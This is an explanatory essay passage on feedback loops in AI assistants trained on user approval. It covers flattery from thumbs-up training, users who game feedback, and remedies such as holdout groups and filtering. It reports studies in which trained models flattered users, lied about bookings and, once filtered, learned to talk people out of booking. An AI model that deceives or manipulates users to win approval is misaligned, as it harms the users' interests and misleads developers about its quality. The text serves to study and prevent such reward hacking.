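These accounts are a company's explanation of its own mistake, and they don't separate the effect of the thumbs signal from the effects of the other changes. The episode suggests that training on approval can produce flattery, but the update lasted only a few days, which is too short to show whether flattery gradually lowers users' standards.

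### Users who act for the training system

People who know that a system learns from them may act to teach it. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 34 users of social media services such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Users deliberately clicked on posts to get more like them, and quickly skipped posts they disliked. The paper opens with a student who also skips videos she normally enjoys because her feed has become repetitive, so recording each skip as dislike would misrepresent her preferences.

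Li and colleagues call such actions intentional implicit feedback, because they look like ordinary use but people intend them as messages to the system. Participants in the highlights experiment did something similar. Those whose highlights controlled the AI's suggestions marked 45% of the reading material, compared with 5% in the other group. Qin and colleagues describe this as "feeding the AI". A developer would learn little about what readers found important from highlights covering nearly half the text.

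Strategic users can also exaggerate their edits. Suppose an assistant writes 300 words, a user wants 200, and the assistant moves halfway toward the length of each edited text. An honest edit to 200 words makes the next draft 250 words long. A user who understands the rule can instead cut the 300-word draft to 100 words and get 200 next time. A developer who takes the log at face value then overestimates both how bad the draft was and how short the user likes their texts. In terms of reward-rational choice, the developer has missed that the user was choosing the next draft as well as this one.

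A user who deliberately gives feedback may reveal more about their considered wishes than one who clicks out of habit. A separate control, such as "use this to personalize my responses", would let people teach the assistant without changing how they otherwise use it. Qin and colleagues similarly suggest keeping highlights made for reading separate from those meant for the AI.

Williams and colleagues point out that users could, deliberately or by accident, give feedback that trains a model to behave harmfully only toward users who share their profile.

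### Weakening the loop

To measure an assistant's influence, a developer needs to compare how users changed with how they would have changed without that influence. Carroll and colleagues define influence by this comparison, and a holdout group can approximate it. The developer picks users at random and keeps them on an older version, or without the assistant, for months. In *Reactive Writers*, the people who wrote without AI were the comparison group for a single session. They covered a broader range of topics than either assisted group, which the assisted groups' logs alone could not have shown. The comparison has to run long enough to catch effects that appear late, as in Facebook's clickbait experiment. A holdout group can show that an assistant has changed its users, but the developer still has to judge whether the change is good for them.

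Another approach is to limit how much training rewards an assistant for influencing people. Meta's decision to use its biased user signals only for ranking responses is one such limit. Another is to reward each response only for its immediate effect, so that the assistant gains nothing from lowering a user's standards over several months. But Carroll and colleagues show that counting rewards over a shorter period doesn't remove all harmful incentives. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses trust later, so only a longer period penalizes it. Carroll and colleagues also prove that if users would give enough extra approval after being changed, and the period is long enough, a system that adds up approval at each moment will have an incentive to change them. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction could therefore discourage flattery that people soon tire of, while encouraging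 influence that lasts.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that each one's investment benefited the next learner to arrive. This usually reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the normal level in their simple games, but it didn't work well in the simulated news service.

Williams and colleagues tested two remedies on their manipulative models. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harmful encouragement but improved scores on the public tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the filter led the assistant to stop lying about bookings and learn a subtler way to earn approval, which was to discourage people from making them.

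A better remedy for that task would be to check the booking system. If the reward depends on whether people who asked for a ticket received a valid one, the assistant can't raise it by lying or by talking them out of the trip. Hired annotators also offer some protection, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its response. It can learn to exploit weaknesses that many annotators share, but it can't tailor its response to the weaknesses of a particular annotator.

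For personal advice there is often no such record, so the developer has to rely on users' opinions. Asking users later gives them time to discover mistakes, but it also gives the assistant more time to influence what they think. The developer can compare their answers with those of a holdout group and read a sample of conversations from each group of users, especially small groups with unusually high approval.
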